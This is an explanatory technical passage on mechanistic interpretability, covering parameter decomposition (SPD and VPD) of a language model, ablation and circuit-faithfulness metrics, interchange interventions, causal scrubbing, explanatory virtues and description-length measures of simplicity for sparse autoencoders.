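where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. Training asks for the original output under these random masks, and a separate penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent keeps a high importance only if reducing its strength does damage. This stochastic method (SPD) recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD couldn't handle.

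### Why the ablations are adversarial

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version, VPD, to a complete language model in 2026. In VPD, each component must be simple, and the components must sum to the network's weights. As few of them as possible should be needed on any given input, and any set that includes the needed ones must be enough to produce the output.

VPD easily satisfies the requirement that the parts sum to the original weights, because it adds a leftover piece for each weight matrix, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. It treats this piece as unnecessary on every input and penalises its size.

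VPD requires a sufficient set of components to stay sufficient when other components are switched back on. Suppose a weight of 3 is written as 3 + 5 − 5. Removing both the 5 and the −5 leaves the weight unchanged, so both would appear unnecessary in a test that removes them together. Removing only the −5 turns the weight into 8, so under VPD both pieces would have to count as needed wherever that weight matters. The same requirement rules out the lookup table made of weights, with one invented piece per training input, because switching on the pieces for other inputs would disrupt the output. It also means that if one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

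Random masks can miss violations of this demand. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents feed into an output, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. Under random masks their effects mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. But a mask that keeps all the positive ones and removes all the negative ones produces an error of 5. VPD therefore also trains against masks optimised to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found decompositions trained without this step in which such masks made predictions worse than random ones.

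However, a test that gives the optimiser complete freedom would be too strict. A network that packs many mechanisms into a few units always has small, unrelated disturbances from the inactive mechanisms, much like the 100 subcomponents here. An optimiser that adds up all the disturbances of one sign can ruin the output of a decomposition that most people would accept. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same settings on every sequence in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise on one input. They don't have a general answer to how much robustness is enough.

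Simplicity needs more than the rank-one form, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share one rank-one piece. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece matters. For a piece that matters s times in a batch, with importance 1 each time, it is proportional to

s · log2(1 + s)

The penalty is about 4,484 units for one piece that matters 500 times, and about 3,986 in total for two pieces that matter 250 times each. Splitting the piece therefore lowers the penalty if its two functions arise on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used piece must be specified more precisely, but they say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

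### VPD on a language model

VPD decomposed the language model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices, but not the matrices that convert words to activations and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in a text.

The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent switched on, and without the leftover pieces, the loss was 2.72. With only the subcomponents that mattered at each position, it was 2.94, a perplexity about 26% higher than the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the original model had reached the same loss after only 12% of its training computation. The short description thus loses much of what the model learned late in training.

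The figure of 205 depends on the weight of the importance penalty. If the weight is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. This weight replaces APD's k as the setting that determines how short the description is, and Bushnaq and colleagues list it among the settings that need the most tuning.

The robustness requirement is only partly met. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the optimiser took 20 steps to find damaging masks, 3.8 when it took 80, and 40 when it took 320. Masking some sets of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore still changes the output drastically.

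Bushnaq and colleagues then compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less for the same amount of activity, whether they counted active parts per weight table, active parts per layer or active weights. But they had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output, which favoured VPD. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had the best trade-off everywhere.

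The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders trained in this way and for VPD. A replacement layer can receive either the original model's activations or the activations that earlier replacements produce, including their errors.

| Method and training input | Tested on original activations | Tested on replacements' activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
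| Transcoders, replacements' activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but fail badly under the others. They have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which a faithful copy of each layer wouldn't need to do. So the evidence for VPD is stronger on stability across conditions than on compression.

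VPD showed little feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the main run's number, and between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use in every run. This count excludes subcomponents active less than once in a million words or word pieces, a stricter cut-off than the one behind the figure of 10,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% for the per-layer transcoders over the same eightfold increase. The masks explain the difference, because if VPD split one mechanism into many near-duplicates and marked most of them unnecessary, the masks would switch some of them back on and make the output too large.

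VPD is weaker on consistency across random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated each decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece with its most similar counterpart in another run. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The columns of VPD's subcomponents averaged 0.48 and the rows 0.52. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.44 and 0.35 when trained on the final output, but 0.81 and 0.61 when trained in the usual way on each layer's output. Whole VPD subcomponents scored only 0.28, partly because the similarity of two column-times-row products is the similarity of the columns multiplied by that of the rows. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one.

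A subcomponent can also span several of the units that circuit researchers normally use. In the model's second layer, one subcomponent of the weights that determine where attention goes has large entries in several attention heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other subcomponents of these weights had very little effect. A circuit whose nodes are whole heads would split this mechanism across several nodes.

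To test their method in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced fewer side effects, and they had picked an example that suited their method. They also drew graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another on particular prompts. These graphs show how information flows but don't include the functions that connect the parts, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

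Larger models may be harder to decompose. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one weight table from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time for VPD's components, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for components from their own method. In that method, each sparse feature of the activations also switches one weight component on or off, and the components must reproduce the weight table's output directly. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow many decompositions and that the activations help choose among them. But they dropped VPD's ablation training after finding mixed or negative effects, so their training doesn't require that any set containing the needed components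 suffices.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may need several rank-one pieces in several weight tables. SPD's toy networks were simple enough for researchers to see which pieces belonged together, but for the language model Bushnaq and colleagues needed an explicit rule. They group subcomponents so as to minimise

cost = Σ s · (log2 k + α · R), summed over all groups

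Here k is the number of groups, s is the number of positions at which a group matters, and R is the number of rank-one pieces in the group. A group matters whenever any of its pieces does. The log2 k term is the number of bits needed to name one group out of k. The α · R term represents the size of the weights someone has to inspect to understand what happened at a single position. The formula leaves out the bits needed to transmit all the groups' weights once, on the grounds that they become negligible over a large enough dataset.

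The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually chooses one of the merges that give the lowest values of the objective being minimised, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum. It continues until only one group remains, then returns to the point at which merging stopped lowering the objective.

The weight α determines how large the groups are. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so that naming one takes 13.3 bits, and two single-piece groups each matter at 1,000 positions, 500 of which they share. Describing them separately takes 2,000 × (13.3 + α) bits. The merged group matters at 1,500 positions and takes 1,500 × (13.3 + 2α) bits, which is fewer only if α is below about 6.6. If the two groups shared 90% of their positions, merging would shorten the description for any α below about 60. If they shared 10%, α would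 have to be below about 0.74.

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a general version of this calculation as a guide to choosing α. To use it, a researcher must first decide how often two pieces should coincide. They didn't search carefully over values of α, and they say the groups they report may not be the best ones. The rule groups pieces only by whether they matter at the same position in a text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different words. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their own analysis, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

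## Measuring fit and informativeness

An investigator with several candidate descriptions, such as a decision tree, a circuit and a set of parameter components, must compare each with the network. The fit score depends on which inputs the investigator uses, how they measure the distance between outputs, and whether they also compare intermediate states. If a description leaves out parts of the network, the score also depends on what replaces those parts.

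### Inputs and distances

The description "the output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise" fits network A perfectly on the four pairs of 0s and 1s. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the test lowers the fit to four out of five.

The simplest measure of fit is the agreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which the description and the network give the same answer. It can rank descriptions differently from KL divergence. Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. One description gives 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.49 and 0.51. Only the first description agrees with the network that "yes" is likelier, but its KL divergence from the network is 0.45 bits, compared with 0.035 bits for the second.

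A third common measure is the share of the loss that a description recovers:

(baseline loss − loss with the description) / (baseline loss − network's loss)

The percentage of loss recovered depends on the baseline. VPD's decomposition of a language model had a loss of 2.94 with only the needed subcomponents, compared with 2.71 for the original model. That would be 97% recovered with a baseline loss of 10, but 90% with a baseline of 5. Because the measure compares average losses, a description can also score 100% without matching the network's outputs, for example if it makes its mistakes on different inputs.

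If a network already fails at a task, removing a part can't lower its accuracy, even if that part does relevant work. For experiments that remove a single attention head, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore recommends a continuous metric that is not already at its limit. It also recommends checking that the code removes the right numbers, and comparing the head with randomly chosen heads and with others in its layer. That comparison should use inputs that were not used to select the head.

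### What replaces the missing parts

An investigator can test the claim that network A's second hidden unit, h2, doesn't matter by replacing its activation with zero, with its mean over the four inputs (0.25), or with its value on a randomly chosen input. The network's original outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

| Replacement for h2 | Outputs on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Exactly right | Average error |
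|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Mean | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Resampled | 0 or −2, 1 or −1, 1 or −1, 2 or 0 | 62.5% | 0.75 |

The claim looks best under zero ablation because h2 is already zero on three of the four inputs. Mean ablation sets h2 to a value it doesn't have on any of the four.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, bases its case for resampling on what "this part doesn't matter" should mean. Usually it means that the part's activation carries no information relevant to the behaviour, and rarely that the network would work equally well without the part. Resampling tests this directly, because the activation keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network, whose later layers may receive values they never received in training.

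*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders) lists six choices behind any ablation test of a circuit: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what values to insert; at which words to insert them; whether to destroy or restore the signal; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. The paper compares seven published studies, no two of which made the same choices.

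Miller and colleagues then rescored a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name "Mary". The score was the gap between the circuit's logits for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. Logits are the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%, after replacing nodes outside the circuit with mean activations at specific words. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the gap was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every word rather than at specific words. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

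The score even depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real circuit, taking the percentages first also gave much higher scores. The scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

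Miller and colleagues re-examined one of the tiny transformers on which ACDC had seemed to fail. One edge in this network carries only information about each word's position, which is the same for every input. The edge can be removed under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but must be kept under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had compared ACDC's resampled circuits with a "true" circuit that was correct only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The best circuit therefore depends on the kind of ablation as well as the behaviour and the prompts. For the sentences about John and Mary, an investigator should use zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to take that mechanism as given.

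### What a benchmark can standardise

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, settled many of these choices by convention. Their benchmark covers four tasks and pairs every input with a fixed second input that supplies the replacement activations. It also has a private test set, so nobody can tune a method to the final questions. It defines a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

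where m is a difference in logits and "empty" is the network with every part ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network on this measure.

To avoid depending on a threshold, the benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots f against size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards methods that find the parts that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which rewards methods that match the network, including the parts that make it worse at the task. A method whose circuits had f = 1.2 at every size would get 1.2 on the first score, apparently better than the network, and 0.2 on the second, where 0 is best.

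These areas barely reflect performance on very small circuits, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges take up only 1% of the horizontal axis. A method that recovered nothing at up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015 on the second measure, close to the best results in the benchmark. Yet the circuit that ACDC found for the war prompts has only 0.2% of the edges. A method that recovered nothing until more than half the edges were present could still score 0.75, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

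Gradient-based estimates of each edge's importance did best overall when the method averaged gradients over several steps between the two inputs. Patching every edge exactly did worse in some cases. On the name task with Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion weights, exact patching scored 0.49 and the best gradient-based estimate scored 0.01, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Circuits also scored better when the method that found them used the same kind of ablation as the benchmark.

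*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects each worked particularly well in a public competition on the same metrics.

A circuit can also match the network while leaving out its backup parts. Suppose two parts of a network do the same job, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour, but if that part is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails and the network still works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a completeness criterion that detects this omission. It requires that, for every set K of parts in the circuit, the circuit without K behaves like the network without K. A circuit with 20 parts has over a million such sets, so in practice investigators can check only some of them. A companion criterion, minimality, requires every part to make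 a difference in at least one such test. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar requirements into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits.

### Swapping internal states

Ablation can show that a part matters, but a description of an algorithm also specifies what the part's state stands for. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. According to one description, the network computes a + b at a certain location and then adds c. The investigator runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the state at that location with the state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the description is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

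This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the description were wrong, the network's output would usually differ from the description's prediction. For example, if the location stored only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it stored the complete sum, the output would be 15. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the output matches the prediction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that researchers use this graded measure because perfect agreement is rare.

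The test can find faults that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output on all four possible true-or-false inputs. The description has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs to swap. Six of the 32 swaps fail, so the accuracy on this test is 81.25%.

It can also distinguish between two descriptions of network A. The first is A's own algorithm, whose intermediate variables are the count of 1s and the excess over one. The second is B's algorithm, whose variables are the values of B's two hidden units. When the investigator swaps one hidden unit at a time in network A, the first description predicts all 32 results, while the second predicts only 12, however its two variables are assigned to the units.

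The result depends on how much the investigator swaps at once. If they replace A's whole hidden layer with its state from another input, A produces the output for that other input. Every description with the right input-output behaviour predicts this, so "the hidden layer stores the difference between the inputs" scores 100% even though it fits the internals poorly. A swap is informative only when the network combines the inserted state with something from the original input, as it combines a + b with c in the addition example.

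The choice of input pairs matters for a similar reason. If two inputs have the same value of a + b, swapping their states should change nothing, so a location with no role in the computation would also pass. Testing every combination is usually impossible. For a toy network with 81 inputs, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts 6,561 swaps that take one variable's value from another input and 531,441 that take two variables' values from two other inputs.

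Mueller and colleagues applied the test to two-digit addition. In one natural description, the model stores whether to carry a 1. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry and adding 30 + 47 doesn't, so inserting the second carry state into the first sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method they tried found a convincing carry state. The best accuracy was 65% in Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. The benchmark leaves out inputs the model gets wrong, so its scores don't show whether a description explains the model's mistakes.

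A variable may be spread over many units, so investigators often rotate the activation vector into new coordinates, swap a few of these, and rotate back. One method learns the rotation that maximises interchange accuracy. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question, this method averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma-2, compared with 63% for selecting ordinary units and 54% for selecting sparse autoencoder features. This is some evidence against using sparse autoencoder features as units of description, although the learned rotation had the advantage of training on the description itself.

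That advantage can become too large. Gauderis and colleagues cite a proof that, with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm can be matched to any network. This makes the 2025 competition, in which non-linear mappings substantially improved the scores, hard to interpret. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also warns that inserting values along chosen directions can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, so that the behaviour changes as predicted but for a different reason.

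Even so, interchange interventions provide evidence that simpler methods can't. A probe, a small model trained to read information from the activations, can succeed even when the network never uses that information. An importance score measures how strongly a location affects the output but not what its state represents. Geiger and colleagues found that a network with 88% accuracy on a hard test of logical inference partly followed the algorithm behind the test, while a network with 46% accuracy showed no sign of it.

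### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test predictions about how an output will change, while causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave the behaviour intact. In the addition example, (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 9) have the same value of a + b, so inserting the second input's state into the first run should leave the output at 6.

Redwood Research illustrates the full procedure with a network that has three internal parts. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first input number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part C is irrelevant, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the investigator can replace part A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs. Part C's activation can come from any input.

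The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each activation, it picks a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent at that point, then does the same for the activations that feed into it. Different parts of one run can therefore come from different inputs. After many runs, the investigator compares the average performance with the original network's. If scrubbing lowers performance, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

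A description can pass scrubbing and still be wrong. Scrubbing tests only which inputs are interchangeable at a location, so it can't distinguish "this location stores a + b" from "this location stores minus (a + b)". Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. For example, a description of Network A might wrongly claim that the hidden layer stores the signed difference between the inputs. Under that description, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are interchangeable, since both have a difference of zero. Swapping their hidden states leaves the output at 0, so the description passes.

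A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important allows no swaps and always passes. The score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how many swaps the hypothesis allowed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three tests. The strictest is full causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the description and on the network to correspond throughout. The middle test checks for agreement only one step after each intervention.

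### Fit for every part

A description can pass all of these tests as a whole even when it describes the network's parts badly. For example, suppose a description gives a value for A's first hidden unit that is always 1 too high and a value for the second that is always 0.5 too high. The output is h1 − 2·h2, so the two errors cancel and the description predicts every output correctly.

Gauderis and colleagues rule this out with a requirement called compositional faithfulness. Someone who has only the description of a part must be able to reconstruct what the part does, within a tolerance ε:

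distance(part, part rebuilt from its description) ≤ ε, for every part described

With ε = 0.1, both faulty descriptions fail. Errors in the parts can add up, so keeping each part within ε does not guarantee that the whole stays within ε. In network A, an error of up to ε in each hidden unit can shift the output by as much as 3ε.

The requirement also excludes empty labels such as "it computes a mathematical function". If both of A's hidden units have this label, they get the same reconstructed function. But on the input (1, 0) the units have the values 1 and 0, so that function is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The label therefore fails for any tolerance below 0.5.

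Computing the distance still requires a set of inputs. Gauderis and colleagues suggest natural inputs for describing ordinary behaviour, and interventions for giving a causally accurate description. The requirement doesn't limit the description's length, so a lookup table for every unit would satisfy it.

### How much a description rules out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include precision, their counterpart of informativeness, among their explanatory virtues, properties that they take to be signs that an explanation is true. They draw the virtues from several accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and define many of them with probabilities. For an explanation E, four of the definitions are

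accuracy = P(data | E)
precision = the expected value of log P(data | E), if E is true
unification = precision − the expected sum of log P(each observation | E)
fruitfulness = P(new data | E)

Accuracy concerns the data that the explanation was built to fit, while precision doesn't depend on the actual data at all. Suppose a network has four possible outputs. A description that gives each a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits per case, whatever happens, so its precision is −2 bits. Another description gives 0.9 to one output and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. A correct prediction then costs 0.15 bits and a wrong one 4.91. If the description is right 90% of the time, the average cost is

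0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.91 ≈ 0.63 bits

and its precision is −0.63 bits. If it is right only 60% of the time, its precision is unchanged, but the average cost rises to 2.05 bits, slightly worse than the uniform description. It has to be right about 61% of the time to break even.

Unification measures how much an explanation connects observations to each other. Suppose two outputs are each yes or no. A description that treats them as independent, fair coin tosses has a precision of −2 bits and a unification of 0. A second description also treats yes and no as equally likely for each output, but requires the two outputs to match. It predicts either output alone no better than the first description does, but its precision is −1 bit and its unification is 1 bit, because one output determines the other.

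Fruitfulness is calculated the same way as accuracy, but on data that were unavailable when someone made the explanation. The new data can resemble the old, or an investigator can look for cases where the explanation is likely to fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric rates the second kind of test higher. The input (0.5, 0.5) is a test of this kind for a description of network A based only on 0s and 1s.

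### Hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. One of his examples is the myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits the underworld. The myth makes a testable prediction, but someone could replace its characters without changing that prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation of the seasons because its details are harder to replace without changing what it predicts.

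Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log accuracy − complexity

so that no small edit improves the total. If the logarithm is in base 2 and complexity is a length in bits, this quantity is exactly the MDL total with its sign reversed. The formula itself is an ordinary penalised likelihood, and the only addition is the word "local". The best explanation overall automatically meets the condition, but so can many worse ones. In the earlier table of invented rules, the short rule had a total of 121 bits and the long rule 101. If no small edit shortens either total, both are hard to vary, and the condition doesn't choose between them.

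Which edits count as small also depends on the language of the description. The formula doesn't quite fit the example. The myth can still be at a local maximum, because replacing Demeter with another goddess whose name is equally long changes neither accuracy nor complexity. Requiring every edit to make the total strictly worse would exclude the myth, but it would also exclude any good explanation that contains a word with a synonym of the same length.

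The condition is more useful as a check on a finished description. An investigator can delete or alter each clause in turn and see whether the total gets worse. If deleting a clause doesn't make the total worse, the clause is unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that sparse autoencoders often fail this check, because some of their features have little effect on the network's output.

They also give a separate measure for an extra assumption H that someone adds to rescue an explanation from awkward data:

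ad-hocness = P(H) − P(H | E, background theory)

A positive value means the rest of the explanation makes the assumption less likely than it was by itself. The measure adds something to a penalised likelihood because it concerns how well the parts of an explanation support one another. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and claims about a network's internals rarely have an agreed source for them.

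### When the virtues conflict

The virtues can conflict, and they have no fixed weights in the framework. A complete trace of a network's calculations is accurate and precise, but it is extremely long and does not help with new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be testable and to describe a causal mechanism. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important of the remaining virtues, and say that further trade-offs depend on the explanation's purpose.

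An investigator can first discard candidates that fail an essential requirement, then those that are not on the trade-off frontier. If several are left, the intended use can decide. Someone who wants to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has reason to put fruitfulness first, while someone who wants to edit the network needs parts that respond to interventions as described. Stating the use before scoring the candidates prevents an investigator from choosing weights that favour a preferred description. Counting each candidate's virtues would be a mistake, because several overlap. Precision already includes unification, for instance, so counting both would reward unification twice.

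### Scoring plain-language labels

Descriptions in words don't come with probabilities, so researchers need another way to score them. Suppose an investigator has labelled a feature "words about dogs". A common test measures how well the feature's activations can be reconstructed from that label. A second language model receives the label and some new text, but not the activations. It predicts where the feature will be active, or how strongly, and the investigator compares its predictions with the real activations.

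Labels that are too broad or too narrow produce different errors. Suppose the feature is active on 20 of 1,000 passages, and all 20 are about dogs. The figures in the table hold if the second model applies each label perfectly.

| Label | Predicted active | Correct among these | Active passages found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animals" | 100 | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| "Dogs" | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
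| "Poodles" | 4 | 100% | 20% | 98.4% |
| "Never active" | 0 | none predicted | 0% | 98% |

The broad label produces false alarms, and the narrow one misses most of the active passages. Missing those passages barely lowers overall accuracy, because the feature is so rarely active that even the label "never active" would be 98% accurate.

Balancing the sample creates the opposite problem. If the investigator tests the 20 active passages and 20 random inactive ones, only one or two of the inactive passages will be about other animals, so the label "animals" will look almost perfect. To show that the label is too broad, the test needs inactive passages close to its meaning, such as ones about cats and horses. Testing only the passages that activate the feature most strongly would hide this fault completely. It could also make a label that is too narrow look right, if those passages happened to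 be about poodles.

A low score can also mean that the second model misapplied a good label, which might score higher with a stronger model. The investigator should therefore test all rival labels with the same model and passages. The test also covers only what activates the feature. Even if a label predicts every activation, the investigator needs an ablation or an interchange intervention to find out what the network does with the feature.

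## Measuring simplicity in bits

A description that gives a lookup table for every unit can pass every test of fit, so an investigator also has to measure how simple each candidate description is. The three main measures are the number of parts in a description, its length in a fixed code, and the length of the shortest program that produces it.

### Parts, codes and programs

Suppose three candidate descriptions each pick out the part of a language model that handles some task. The model has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 32,000 edges. With a fixed-length code for edges and another for heads, naming an edge takes log2 32,000 ≈ 15.0 bits and naming a head takes log2 144 ≈ 7.2 bits.

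| Description | Parts | Bits in the code | Bits of data in the shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scattered edges | 10 | 150 | 128 |
| 15 scattered heads | 15 | 108 | 66 |
| All 36 heads in layers 1 to 3 | 36 | 258 | 7 |

A different description is simplest under each measure. The ten edges have the fewest parts, the fifteen heads take the fewest bits in the code, and the 36 heads have the shortest program. A program can specify all 36 heads with just the numbers of the first and last layers, at 3.6 bits each. A program can also save some bits on the scattered lists, because the order of the names doesn't matter, but it can't save any more if the choice follows no pattern. The last column leaves out the length of the instructions around the data, which depends on the programming language.

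Researchers who penalise the number of active features or edges are measuring simplicity by counting parts. The count is easy to compute, but it ignores the fact that specifying one part out of a million takes more bits than specifying one out of ten. A code accounts for this difference, but it still can't use a regularity to shorten the description unless its designer provided for it, as with "every head in these layers".

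### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. It accounts for every regularity that a program can express, but no algorithm can compute it for every string. Confirming that no shorter program outputs x requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them.

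Any program that produces a string sets an upper limit on the string's complexity, but lower limits are much harder to establish. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which shows that every system of formal proof has a ceiling. The system can't prove that any particular string's complexity is above that ceiling, although nearly all long strings are that complex. The ceiling is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes. For any sizeable description, "the shortest program" therefore means the shortest anyone has found.

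The measure also depends on the programming language. Adding a fixed-length interpreter turns a program in one language into a program in another, so the complexities of a string in the two languages differ by at most a constant, C, which doesn't depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter for descriptions short enough for people to read. Changing the language can shift the gap between two candidates by up to 2C bits. If C is 5,000, that can easily reverse the ranking of a 40-bit rule and a 90-bit rule.

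The two small algorithms from earlier show how this happens. In a language with arithmetic and ReLU, network A's algorithm takes five operations: add, subtract one, apply ReLU, double, subtract. Network B's algorithm, which computes the absolute value of a difference, also takes five: subtract, apply ReLU, negate, apply ReLU again, add. If the language also has an absolute-value instruction, B's algorithm takes only two operations, while A's still takes five as written. So B's algorithm is either as simple as A's or much simpler, depending on whether the language includes that instruction.

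A fixed code doesn't escape this dependence, but it puts the conventions where others can see them and change them.

### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply such a code to sparse autoencoders. They imagine a sender transmitting a network's activations to a receiver, within some tolerance for error. The sender transmits the autoencoder's decoder once, then sends the active features and their strengths for each token (a word or piece of a word). The receiver uses these to rebuild the activations.

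If L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

L0 · (B + log2 D)

The log2 D term is the number of bits needed to name a feature. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same error, but each one takes more bits to name. Minimising L0 alone leaves out these extra bits and so leads to ever wider dictionaries.

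For a publicly available autoencoder trained on GPT-2, L0 is 65 and D is 25,000, and Ayonrinde and colleagues set B at 7. Naming a feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its activation strength takes another 7, so describing a token takes 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits. They compare this with sending all 768 activations directly, and with using a dictionary that has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this dictionary would have 50,257^128 entries, and naming one would take about 1,999 bits.

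| What the sender transmits for each token | Published bits | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 65 features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| All 768 activations | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry from a dictionary of all possible texts | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The published figure in the last row is wrong. It equals 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds the bits for the strength to the bits for the name, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. With this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest code of the three, but the giant dictionary's code is 1.4 times as long rather than ten times, and it is now shorter than the code for the raw activations.

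Two other details affect the comparison in opposite directions. The formula includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 features, but the receiver doesn't need the order. Omitting it would save about 300 bits per token. The autoencoder's features also explain only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison slightly unfair.

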